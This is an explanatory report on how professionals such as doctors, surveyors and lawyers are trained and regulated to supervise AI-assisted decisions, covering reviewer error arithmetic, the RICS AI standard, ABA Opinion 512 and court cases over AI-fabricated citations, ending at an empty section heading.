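# Training requirements and professional standards for supervising AI-assisted decisions

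## What it means to supervise an AI-assisted decision

Supervising an AI-assisted decision means checking what an AI system has recommended, drafted or done, and changing it where it is wrong. Doctors, lawyers, surveyors and pilots now do some of this work, and most of the rules they work under still hold the professional responsible for the result. In this report, "reviewer" means the person with that duty, whatever title a given rule uses. Professional bodies and governments must decide what training or certificate a reviewer needs, and whether the requirement changes when a system acts without waiting for approval.

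*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines what human oversight consists of, using the example of an emergency department doctor who has ordered a CT scan of a patient's head. An AI tool analyses the images, highlights a suspect region and gives a score for the probability of a haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). The tool may highlight healthy tissue or miss a real bleed, and the doctor has to know enough to notice either error.

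A clinician supervising an AI tool that scores scans has to be able to read the scan herself so that she can check the score against her own reading. She also needs to know something about the tool. AHPRA, Australia's regulator of health practitioners, expects practitioners to understand a tool's training, intended use and limitations, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. For instance, if the developers trained the tool only on adults, its score for an infant may be unreliable.

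How hard it is to check an AI tool's output depends a good deal on the form that output takes. A clinician can verify a highlighted region quickly by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis, that this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis.

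A clinician cannot detect some of an AI tool's errors, however much she knows. Suppose that over a year the tool gives many patients a score of 80% for a bleed, but only half of them turn out to have one. She sees those patients one at a time and, as Sánchez points out, cannot judge how well the scores match outcomes across a population. Someone else has to compare the scores with the outcomes across all the cases. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and distinguish it from real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report.

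A doctor who notices an error also needs to be able to act on it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), takes four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. Training helps a reviewer use the information and may shape her intentions, but it cannot give her the means to intervene or the authority to override. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment services, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories and advisers had formal authority to change the result. The advisers had too little training, which a course would have addressed, but they also had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged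 or prohibited changes.

### Who makes the output take effect

An AI system is advisory if its output takes effect only after a person adopts it, and autonomous if its output takes effect without a person first approving that case. The distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. The head-scan tool is advisory if nothing happens to the patient until the doctor accepts the finding. If the hospital also lets the score reorder the reading queue without anyone approving the change, that output is autonomous, so the same software is both advisory and autonomous. Sánchez describes a clearer case of autonomy, in which a system screens people with diabetes for retinal disease and no specialist re-reads the images at the point of care.

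Responsibility tends to depend on whether the AI assists a professional or acts in their place. Dubai's health chief, Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, distinguished AI that assists a doctor from AI that is itself the care provider (Gulf News, *Dubai’s health chief*). He said the physician is responsible when AI assists, though some responsibility shifts to the developer if the product is defective. He did not think "we're there yet" with AI as the care provider.

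A weakness of this test is that a doctor who accepts every suggestion has formally adopted each one, yet her patients get whatever the software produced. EDPS calls such decisions "quasi-automation". Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the score. EDPS argues that where people rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously. That is prudent, but it requires data on how often reviewers depart from the advice. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, since reviewers would be right to agree often with a very accurate tool. The formal test is cruder but easier to write into a rule, because anyone can apply it by looking at the workflow.

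There are several arrangements between checking everything in advance and checking nothing:

- prior review of every case, in which a person checks each one before the output takes effect;
- retrospective review of every case, in which a person checks each one after the output has taken effect;
- dip sampling, in which a person checks a random selection of outputs; and
- review only of the cases that the system refers to a person.

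The AI remains advisory in every case only if a person reviews every output before it takes effect. EDPS regards this period as critical because the reviewer can still prevent harm. Retrospective review comes too late for that, so it may work well enough for a wrong bill, which someone can cancel, but poorly for a drug the patient has already swallowed.

Dip sampling takes less work than reviewing every output, but it is easy to expect too much of it. If a tool errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer recognises 40% of the errors in the outputs she checks, a sample of 100 outputs has about a one-in-three chance of revealing any error. With enough cases, sampling gives an organisation an estimate of how well a system performs, but it does not directly help people whose cases are not sampled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in what it calls over-the-loop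 oversight, which scales to large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late.

*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, explains that people are usually the bottleneck in a decision process and cannot monitor every prediction, so the conventional solution is to have the machine refer cases to them. This works only if the system identifies its own hard cases. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers gave it no way to hand the case over. When the system is confident but wrong, the case never reaches the reviewer, so her training cannot help her catch the error.

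### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss problems that the tool fails to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both types of error. In an error of commission, the tool highlights a bleed and the doctor treats the patient for one, even though the patient's condition and the rest of the scan point elsewhere. In an error of omission, the tool highlights nothing and the doctor overlooks a real bleed. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, experience weakened the bias but did not remove it.

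The opposite failure is a false override, in which the reviewer replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the broader term "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Overconfident reviewers also do damage, though rules and courses on AI tend to focus on credulous ones.

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it. It would matter even if the AI never broke down, because a doctor who can no longer read a head scan alone has lost her means of checking the tool.

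### The arithmetic of supervision

Some simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer improves matters. Suppose that the AI errs at rate *e*. The reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. If she puts right every error she catches, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the AI's errors that get past her. The second is the errors that she introduces.

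In 10,000 cases, an AI with an error rate of 5% gets 500 wrong. With *d* at 40% and *f* at 1%, the reviewer misses 300 of these errors and spoils 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs, so she lowers the total to 395 errors, or 3.95%. If the AI's error rate is 1%, it gets 100 cases wrong. She misses 60 of these and spoils 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, which raises the error rate to 1.59%, so the patients would have done better without her. At these values of *d* and *f*, the break-even AI error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 2.4%.

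The purpose of training is to raise *d* and lower *f*. Which of the two matters more depends on the tool, as some illustrative values show:

| Reviewer | Final error rate, AI wrong in 5% of cases | Final error rate, AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 1.00% |
| *d* = 40%, *f* = 1% | 3.95% | 1.59% |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 2.95% | 1.39% |
| *d* = 40%, *f* = 0.2% | 3.19% | 0.80% |
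| *d* = 60%, *f* = 3% | 4.85% | 3.37% |

Catching more errors brings the larger gain with the weaker tool, but with the better tool the reviewer has to leave correct outputs alone. Even if she caught every error, wrongly changing 1% of the correct outputs (*f* = 1%) would leave the final error rate at 0.99%, almost the same as the AI's own rate.

The last row of the table describes a reviewer who has become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish the two using signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily she reports one on given evidence. A lecture on the dangers of AI could well shift only her response bias, in which case she would challenge more outputs, both correct and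 incorrect, and *d* and *f* would rise together. Useful training has to improve sensitivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. Mixing these with cases in which it is right would let the trainer measure both rates. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent so far.

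The formula treats *d* as fixed, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If so, *d* falls as *e* falls, and reviewers of a very accurate tool catch fewer of its errors than the table suggests. The choice of tool also affects *d*. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on the false matches of commercial face-recognition algorithms. Their detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest security setting and varied significantly between algorithms with comparable error rates. A reviewer who does well with one tool may therefore do poorly with another.

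The formula also counts every error as equally bad. A missed haemorrhage usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan, and a hospital may reasonably accept a reviewer who adds several minor errors to prevent one grave one. Volume also matters. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

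To measure *d* and *f*, an organisation needs a log of overrides and someone to establish the right answer in each case. To learn whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind, the organisation also needs to record her opinion before she sees the output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this initial opinion. In ordinary work, collecting it means doing much of the task twice.

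### What a regulator can require, and of whom

A professional regulator usually sets and enforces education standards, defines minimum levels of competence and conduct, investigates complaints and enforces discipline, according to WHO's *Health practitioner regulation*. *Regulation of the global orthotist/prosthetist workforce*, on the professions that fit braces and artificial limbs, divides regulation into nine standards, several of which could include a requirement about AI.

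Entry standards and examinations apply only to newcomers. For people who qualified years ago, regulators rely on continuing professional development (CPD), the training professionals must complete after qualifying, called continuing education in the United States. Regulators enforce this requirement. The Academy for Healthcare Science, which keeps a British register, removed two registrants for not completing its CPD audit for 2024/5, according to its *Regulation Board Summary 24 February 2026* (2026). A CPD rule typically sets a minimum amount of education for each year, but a professional can meet it without ever encountering a wrong AI output.

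Conduct rules set out what a professional owes to a client or patient, and they are enforced through discipline, usually after something has gone wrong. Scope of practice, meaning the acts that the law reserves for holders of a given licence, is the most directly relevant to autonomous AI. If only a doctor may prescribe, a system that prescribes without a doctor's approval needs some other legal basis. Training doctors does not provide that basis.

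There is little evidence that any of these powers makes people safer, even without AI. *World Health Organization Guidance on Health Practitioner Regulation* (Badr, Bealchew, Benton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a review of more than 800 documents found only two published comparative studies of how regulatory arrangements affected patient safety. British regulators are still working out what to ask of professionals who use AI. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees them, and 38 regulators and registers committed in September 2026 to developing shared principles (*PSA and 38 health and social care regulators and registers*, 2026).

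A certificate can cover the tool, the person or the organisation. Certifying the tool mainly addresses *e*. The Professional Standards Authority (2026) wants regulators to say publicly that AI should meet safety and efficacy standards before deployment, so that professionals can reasonably expect that assurance. Certifying the person addresses *d* and *f*. Certifying the organisation addresses working conditions, including the time allowed for each case, the freedom to override the AI and whether anyone monitors the results. On liability, Alsheikh-Ali said that a hospital may share the blame if it lets staff use AI without proper vetting, monitoring or training.

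Governments can work on all three together. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the British medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has set ten priorities, including new rules for AI devices, assurance for their deployment and workforce training. Separate certificates for people and tools still leave a gap, because the face-recognition results suggest that the catch rate depends on the pairing of person and tool. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes testing, for each high-risk use, whether people follow the system's good advice and ignore or correct its bad advice. This would in effect measure *d* and *f* before deployment, with the people who will do the job.

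## The binding AI standard for surveyors

Surveyors value property, inspect buildings and manage land and construction costs. Their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), published binding rules on AI in September 2025, and these took effect on 9 March 2026. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out duties for RICS members and regulated firms worldwide. RICS does not test or approve AI tools under these rules. Ward (2026) notes in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that members need not use AI.

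In a RICS professional standard, "must" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" marks recommended best practice, which a member may replace with an alternative that achieves the same or a better outcome. CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), a law firm's briefing for insurers, describes the AI standard as a mixture of the two, but all the requirements in the standard's operative sections use "must". A surveyor therefore cannot replace a required step with an alternative, though she has a good deal of discretion over how she carries it out.

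In disciplinary proceedings, RICS takes its standards into account when deciding whether a member acted appropriately and with reasonable competence. It expects judges to do the same. Under this wording, a breach seems to be strong but not conclusive evidence against a surveyor. Where the standard conflicts with local law, the law prevails, and the member must record the conflict and report it to RICS. Firms in the European Union also have a duty under the EU AI Act concerning their staff's AI literacy.

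### When the rules apply

The standard applies to AI outputs that have a "material impact" on the delivery of a surveying service. Whether an impact is material depends on whether the output can influence the service and, if so, on the nature of that influence. Pullinger and Rowlands give three typical examples: a summary of documents that a surveyor then relies on in a report, text that makes up all or a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The recommendation only tells the surveyor where to look, but it may lead her to leave the rest of the building uninspected.

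According to RICS's guidance page on the standard, *Responsible use of AI*, using AI to manage room bookings would normally be incidental. Customer-service chatbots and AI-drafted emails to clients are less clear and may have a material impact.

A member or firm that decides its use of AI is material must record that decision and the reasons for it. Some surveyors objected to documenting immaterial uses as well, and RICS agreed that they need not, according to its *Response to consultation on the Responsible use of AI professional standard* (2025). This saves small firms some pointless paperwork, but a firm that wrongly considers its use immaterial has no recorded reasoning for anyone to check. If the question of materiality reaches a disciplinary case, RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision.

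### What a surveyor must know

Members who use AI to deliver surveying services must have at least a basic understanding of:

- the different types of AI system, how they work, their limitations and their failure modes (the particular ways in which a system might fail);
- the risk of erroneous output;
- the inherent risk of bias; and
- how AI systems use data, and the risks involved.

RICS deliberately set this minimum low. It told respondents that it wanted individuals to be aware of the risks, not to understand the technical problems, and that they should reasonably assure themselves that they know enough. The standard prescribes no examination or certificate. The four items also concern AI in general, whereas AHPRA, the Australian health regulator, expects practitioners to understand the particular tool they use. A surveyor with a complicated tool may still need to know more than the minimum,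 because her knowledge must be "sufficient and appropriate" for responsible use.

The standard gives firms two duties concerning training. A firm's policies must set out the training, at least annual, that it expects for everyone involved in buying or using AI. The firm decides the content and length of this training, and the standard does not expressly require the firm to provide it. The firm must also train staff who have access to private and confidential data, at least once a year, in managing the risks that AI poses to that data.

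RICS has since added AI to its requirements for continuing professional development (CPD). Under rules in force since 1 January (RICS, 2026), members must complete 20 hours of CPD a year, at least 10 of them structured. At least once every three years, they must spend a structured hour on "AI, data and technology". A webinar or workshop typically counts as structured, but a podcast does not. RICS reviews a percentage of members' records each year, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action.

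An hour every three years is little training, and it need not cover the supervision of AI. It may not have to cover AI at all, since RICS's *CPD learning supporting mandatory topics* lists a webinar on data standards under the same heading. A member who uses AI in her work has needed the basic understanding since March 2026, but she could apparently leave the hour until December 2028.

Surveyors can also take longer courses, but neither the standard nor the CPD rules require them for using AI. RICS runs one with five 90-minute sessions, worth 7.5 hours of CPD, and its members can take a certificate in the ethical building of AI from BCS, the British computing society. In RICS's *Surveying skills report 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents named AI basics and digital foundations among the most useful areas for training, and half reported limited time or resources to train existing staff.

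These rules do not require surveyors to practise on AI outputs with known errors, so a firm can comply without learning what share of errors its surveyors catch or how often they make a correct output wrong.

### From purchase to signature: one valuation

Suppose a small firm values houses for mortgage lenders. It wants an AI tool that selects comparable sales, proposes a valuation and drafts the report. The draft will form a significant part of the surveyor's opinion, so the firm records that the use is material and gives its reasons.

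Before buying the tool, the firm must send written questions to the supplier. As Pullinger and Rowlands list them, they cover:

- the system's environmental impact;
- the stakeholders involved in its development;
- compliance with data and confidentiality law;
- permissions for data and content relating to individuals;
- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps; and
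- the supplier's liability.

The compulsory list does not include the tool's error rate. The firm must also record how much the tool has been tested in practice, but the standard sets no minimum.

Suppliers may not answer a firm's questions about their tools. RICS says that technical detail on third-party tools is generally limited to marketing material, use cases and high-level documentation, and that vendors often call a product "AI-powered" without explaining which functions use AI. The firm may still buy the tool if it identifies the risks of the missing information and records them in its risk register. When some respondents to the consultation raised the lack of information, RICS replied that firms can still choose to go ahead with what they have.

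The firm must then assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the job. It must consider the alternatives, the data risks, the likelihood of error and bias, and the consequences if things go wrong. A standing policy is enough, so the firm does not have to repeat the assessment for every house. The firm also enters the tool in a register of AI systems, with its purpose, date of first use and next review date.

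In a separate risk register, the firm describes each risk's likelihood and impact, its plan for managing the risk and how much risk it is willing to accept, along with a red, amber or green rating. One entry might be that the tool does not account for the building's condition. The staff who make decisions about the firm's use of AI must review and update the register at least quarterly.

Before using the tool, the firm must tell the client in writing when and for what purpose it will use AI. The terms of engagement must also explain how the client can contest the use of AI or seek redress, the extent of indemnity cover for AI if that information is available, and how the client can opt out, "if at all". The firm may therefore refuse an opt-out, but it must say so. It needs express written consent from the people affected before it uploads private and confidential data to the tool.

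Now suppose the AI drafts the valuation and proposes £310,000 based on three nearby sales. The surveyor has inspected the house and seen cracks in a rear wall. RICS's *AVMs*, a case study on automated valuation models (AVMs), warns that these models typically do not account for a property's condition, so she has good reason to doubt the figure.

The surveyor must use her professional judgement, which RICS defines as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism, to decide whether the output is reliable. Her written decision must cover any assumptions, her main concerns and the reason for each, whether anything could lessen those concerns, and how they affect the output's overall reliability. She must then conclude whether she can reasonably use the output for its intended purpose. Here she might write that the tool had no information about the cracks, that she has obtained an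 estimate for the repairs, and that the draft is usable once she has lowered the figure. If she decided it was unusable, she would have to tell the client in writing and include her reasons or a summary of them.

An appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare this decision or supervise its preparation. The record names her, and she accepts responsibility for the use of the output. RICS explains that she is named partly for accountability and partly so that someone can explain the decision later. In judging who is appropriately qualified, the standard relies on competence in surveying and the four items of basic knowledge, and does not require a qualification in AI.

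This is prior review, so the tool is advisory. Under the RICS valuation standards (the Red Book), an automated valuation model's output counts as a written valuation once a member has applied professional judgement to it, so the surveyor cannot treat an adjusted figure as merely the software's.

The written decision probably gives some protection against automation bias, since a surveyor who has to list her concerns must at least look for some, though she could paste the same concerns into every file. The standard does not require her to record her own figure before she sees the AI's, so the file cannot show whether the tool changed her mind.

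### When nobody checks each case

The rules are less strict when a firm uses AI to automate an output or series of outputs, or to produce a high volume of them. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that it is then generally neither necessary nor proportionate to scrutinise each output and write a decision about it. The firm must instead check random dip samples at regular intervals. It remains accountable for every output, including those nobody has read.

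The standard does not define what counts as a high volume. It also does not set a sample size, a sampling interval, a tolerable error rate or a procedure for handling errors found in a sample. CMS suggests that norms for dip sampling may emerge as firms gain experience.

The size of the sample matters a great deal. If 2% of a tool's valuations are seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one of them is

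1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

More than a third of such samples would contain no errors, so even a perfect reviewer would find nothing in them. An imperfect reviewer would also miss some of the errors in the other samples. If she recognises 40% of the errors she sees, her chance of finding one in any given output falls from 2% to 0.8%. Her chance of finding at least one in the whole sample is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%.

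| Outputs sampled | Chance that the sample contains an error | Chance of finding one, if she recognises 60% | Chance of finding one, if she recognises 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 45% | 33% |
| 150 | 95% | 84% | 70% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe. If the true error rate were 5.8%, a perfect reviewer would still find none about one time in twenty. The reviewer who recognises 40% of errors would find none equally often if the true rate were about 14.5%.

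Repeated sampling is more likely to catch an error. Checking 50 outputs a month, even this weaker reviewer has a 91% chance of finding at least one error within six months. But a firm that issues 1,000 valuations a month will have issued about 120 wrong ones by then.

Errors may be especially hard to recognise in valuation, where competent surveyors can reasonably differ over a figure. To check a valuation properly, the surveyor may have to value the property again, perhaps after an inspection. Checking a sample of 400 could easily use up much of the time the automation saved, so firms have a reason to keep samples small.

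RICS has in effect accepted autonomous AI for automated valuations. A valuation outside the sample can reach the client without anyone approving it, and the standard does not require the firm to check even the sampled ones before release. It is a little odd that a firm using AI to draft 20 reports must write a reliability decision for each material output, while a firm that automates 20,000 may write none.

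The exception is defensible because a surveyor who had to sign off 20,000 valuations would soon be approving them unread, and a careful look at a few hundred would probably reveal more about the tool. But the exception is based on volume or automation, regardless of whether there is evidence that the tool rarely errs or how much harm an error would do. It also requires no extra training for the surveyors who check the samples. Sampling is harder to defend when the stakes are higher, as in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing.

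For valuations, RICS suggests a limit based on risk in a case study, which is supporting material and not part of the binding standard. The case study says that AVMs should only support the process, not replace it, in high-risk activities such as valuations that inform lending decisions, legal disputes or investment decisions. But it also reports that mortgage lenders commonly use AVMs for remortgages and low-risk loans, which are also lending decisions, so a firm would struggle to find a clear boundary.

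Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for RICS, defend its approach by arguing that an AI output becomes advice only through a surveyor's judgement. They acknowledge that accountability becomes a more urgent question when an AI agent takes the next step in a workflow on its own, but they answer that the surveyor remains accountable even as the work speeds up. This accountability gives the firm a reason to choose its tools carefully and may help a client recover a loss, but it does not supply the judgement that they say turns an output into advice. RICS itself lists "human-in-the-loop bypass" among the failure modes of AI systems.

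### Objections from practitioners

The consultation on the draft drew 71 respondents. According to RICS, 86% found the requirements clear, but only 61% thought the expectations realistic and 64% said they could adopt the standard. RICS saw "broad consensus across the membership" in the answers, but 71 volunteers are weak evidence of what the membership thinks. Few of them had much experience with specialist systems, as 53% used only generic tools such as ChatGPT in their surveying services and 36% used no AI.

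Respondents often complained about paperwork, particularly on behalf of small firms. Respondents suggested twice-yearly reviews tailored to each tool, or general risk awareness instead of a risk register. RICS replied that quarterly reviews are common and not onerous, and that AI develops quickly. It said a register makes firms consider how to reduce a risk as well as notice it. It also rejected a more risk-based approach as too subjective to regulate effectively. RICS declined to write a separate standard for sole traders but promised them a summary and sample forms.

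RICS's objection to subjectivity is hard to reconcile with its own material impact test, which depends heavily on judgement. Its case for the registers is stronger. A small firm with one or two tools can keep its registers short, and without them it might not know which tools its staff are using. The reliability decisions are likely to take more time than the registers because they recur with each job.

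Other respondents wanted stricter control of competence. One suggestion was tiered training, with core competencies and specialised modules. RICS replied that this becomes very complicated and that its CPD working group had explored the idea for a couple of years before deciding not to pursue it. Another suggestion was to restrict AI tools to people with demonstrable and relevant expertise, which RICS called impractical and inappropriate because AI is already so widespread. RICS also rejected a third-party audit as too onerous and costly.

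These replies explain why the standard has no certificate, but they do not show that self-assessment works. RICS's own survey had found significant inconsistency in members' understanding of AI, and people who know little about a subject are poorly placed to judge whether they know enough.

Some respondents thought a clear warning on AI-generated content should suffice. RICS disagreed, replying that every client is entitled to a surveyor's judgement, not only those who reject the disclaimer. Others considered the existing Red Book sign-off procedures sufficient. RICS responded by adding a similar clause to the AI standard, which is where the requirement for a named surveyor comes from.

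Some practitioners worry more about whether firms can keep up. At a panel reported by RICS (2026), Paul Beeston of the construction consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall said that staff enthusiasm for AI tools often outpaces the procedures firms need to follow before adopting them. He also feared automation bias, though he thought the standard's emphasis on professional scepticism would help.

### Insurers and enforcement

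Professional indemnity insurance pays claims when a surveyor's negligence causes a loss, so insurers have an interest in how surveyors supervise AI. Most of the published commentary comes from law firms that advise insurers. CMS expects the standard to provide clear benchmarks in negligence claims and advises insurers to consider its effect on risk assessment, policy coverage and the investigation of claims. Cusack and Everett (2025), in *A new era for surveyors*, support the standard's aim but warn of a "clear" additional burden, because surveyors will have to invest time and resources in policies, training and records.

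The records could help either side in a claim. A record of a careful reliability decision is evidence that the surveyor did her job. If she wrote down a serious concern and then relied on the output without resolving it, the record would help the claimant. Having no record would breach the standard.

RICS says its minimum insurance policy wording does not exclude using AI to support normal business practice. A firm that develops and sells AI tools should get its insurer's approval, because that work may not count as normal activity. RICS also reports that insurers increasingly require business versions of AI tools, which protect data better than the public versions. This could affect the many surveyors who use generic tools.

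Insurers may also influence training. Today's Conveyancer's *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form* reports that underwriters are asking law firms about their AI governance and whether their staff are trained in AI. If underwriters ask surveying firms the same questions, those firms will have to answer when they apply for cover, which may be well before RICS inspects them.

RICS has begun to check compliance. Clarke (2026), who chairs its Standards and Regulation Board, wrote in the third quarter of 2026 that staff on review visits were looking at how firms apply the standard. RICS intends to publish what it learns early in 2027. Clarke mentions no disciplinary case under the standard, so it is unclear how the Tribunal would treat a surveyor who signed a poor reliability decision, or a firm whose dip samples were too small to reveal problems.

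## How lawyers' existing duties apply to AI tools

Lawyers' professional bodies have mostly explained what existing duties to clients and courts require of lawyers who use AI, whereas RICS wrote a new binding standard. The best-known American example is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, published in July 2024. It covers generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or other content on request.

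The ABA publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which each state may adopt, amend or ignore, but it does not license or discipline lawyers. For example, 40 states have adopted an ABA comment under which lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, but New Jersey's Supreme Court considered it and declined to adopt it, according to LawNext's *N.J. Supreme Court Adopts Tech CLE Requirement* (2025). The ABA's opinions interpret the Model Rules, so they guide state bars and courts without binding them.

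### What Opinion 512 asks of a lawyer

The duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific AI tool she uses, and to keep that understanding up to date. She need not become an expert in AI, and she may draw on someone else's expertise. This standard is more demanding than RICS's minimum, which concerns AI in general, but the opinion prescribes no course or test.

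How much of the output a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. According to the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not necessarily read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. She may also need to check less when she uses a tool designed for legal work, or when she only wants ideas. In a November 2024 opinion quoted in JD Supra's *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence*, the Mississippi Bar similarly said that a lawyer should decide whether she has "a reasonable basis for trusting the tool's output".

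This flexibility is sensible, but the opinion does not specify how many contracts the lawyer should read, and she could easily be too reassured by a small test. As with RICS's dip samples, finding no mistakes in 50 summaries would be weak evidence, because a set of 2,000 could still contain more than 100 faulty ones.

Tools made for lawyers can also be unreliable. Many legal research products search a database of real law and then have a language model answer from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found such products still produced convincing but false statements, known as hallucinations, at rates of 17% to 33%. The products may have improved since those tests, but a vendor's description of its tool is not a good reason for a lawyer to check less.

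Under Opinion 512, lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgement, however good the tool is.

The duty of confidentiality applies before the lawyer has any output to check. Some tools learn from what users type and might reveal one client's information to another user. The opinion requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. In England, an immigration tribunal said in 2026 that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, adds in its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) that the client may permanently lose legal professional privilege, the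 right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court.

Lawyers must tell a client about their use of AI if the client asks, if the terms of engagement require it, or if the output will influence a significant decision, for example by predicting how a case will end. They need not disclose every use. RICS has a stricter rule for surveyors, who must give written notice before every material use.

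The duty of candour forbids lawyers from misleading a court. A lawyer must therefore check the citations and legal analysis in an AI draft before filing it, and correct any false statement she has already made.

The duty of supervision is the closest the opinion comes to a training requirement. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow them. Those efforts include training, which could cover the basics of the technology, the tools' limits, ethical issues and data protection. Each firm decides how long the training lasts and whether to include a test.

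A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time she spends. If she takes 15 minutes to instruct a tool to draft a document, she may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time she takes to review the draft. She generally may not charge a client for learning a tool that she will use regularly in her practice. The New York State Bar Association has likewise told lawyers not to bill for time saved by AI or spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. These rules give hourly lawyers no financial reason to skimp on checking, since they can bill for it, whereas a lawyer on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for it.

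### False citations: *Mata* and *Ayinde*

Courts have enforced these duties most visibly against lawyers who cite cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early example from a federal court in New York, a lawyer filed material that ChatGPT had generated. The opposing lawyer and the court could not find seven of the cases it cited, so the judge ordered the lawyer who filed it to produce them. According to the High Court's account in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), that lawyer did not try to locate the cases, but asked ChatGPT to summarise them. This did not verify the cases, because the summaries came from the same source as the error. In June 2023 the judge called the legal analysis "gibberish" and fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

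*Ayinde* dealt with two English cases. In one, a pupil barrister, still in training, wrote the legal grounds for a homeless man's claim against a London council. She cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the council had to provide temporary accommodation while it reviewed his case, when the statute says only that it may. The council's solicitor said he could not find the cases. The law centre that had instructed her sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the errors as "cosmetic". A judge ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

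The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, and the court did not decide whether she had. In the court's view, either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court.

In the other case, a client was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank and its affiliate. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the same judge they cited it to.

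The High Court said that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation or the National Archives' collection of judgments. The duty also covers a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as it would if she relied on a trainee's work. A tax tribunal had suggested telling the tool not to answer when unsure, but the court doubted that this would materially reduce the risk of wrong answers.

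The Bar Standards Board, the SRA and the Bar Council had all published guidance for English lawyers on the risks of AI by January 2024. The court found that such guidance "on its own is insufficient". It called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from leaders of the profession, such as heads of chambers (barristers' shared offices) and managing partners of law firms. The measures must ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and complies with their duties when using AI, no matter when they qualified. The court warned that it would ask in similar future hearings whether those leaders had met their responsibilities. It did not prescribe a course or certificate, and left the professional bodies to consider urgently what to do.

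The judges decided against contempt proceedings in the housing case, partly because such proceedings could not address possible failings by the people who trained and supervised the barrister. The barrister said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, although her chambers disputed her account of her supervision. The court referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators, and also asked her regulator to consider how she had been supervised.

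### How many cases, and what sanctions

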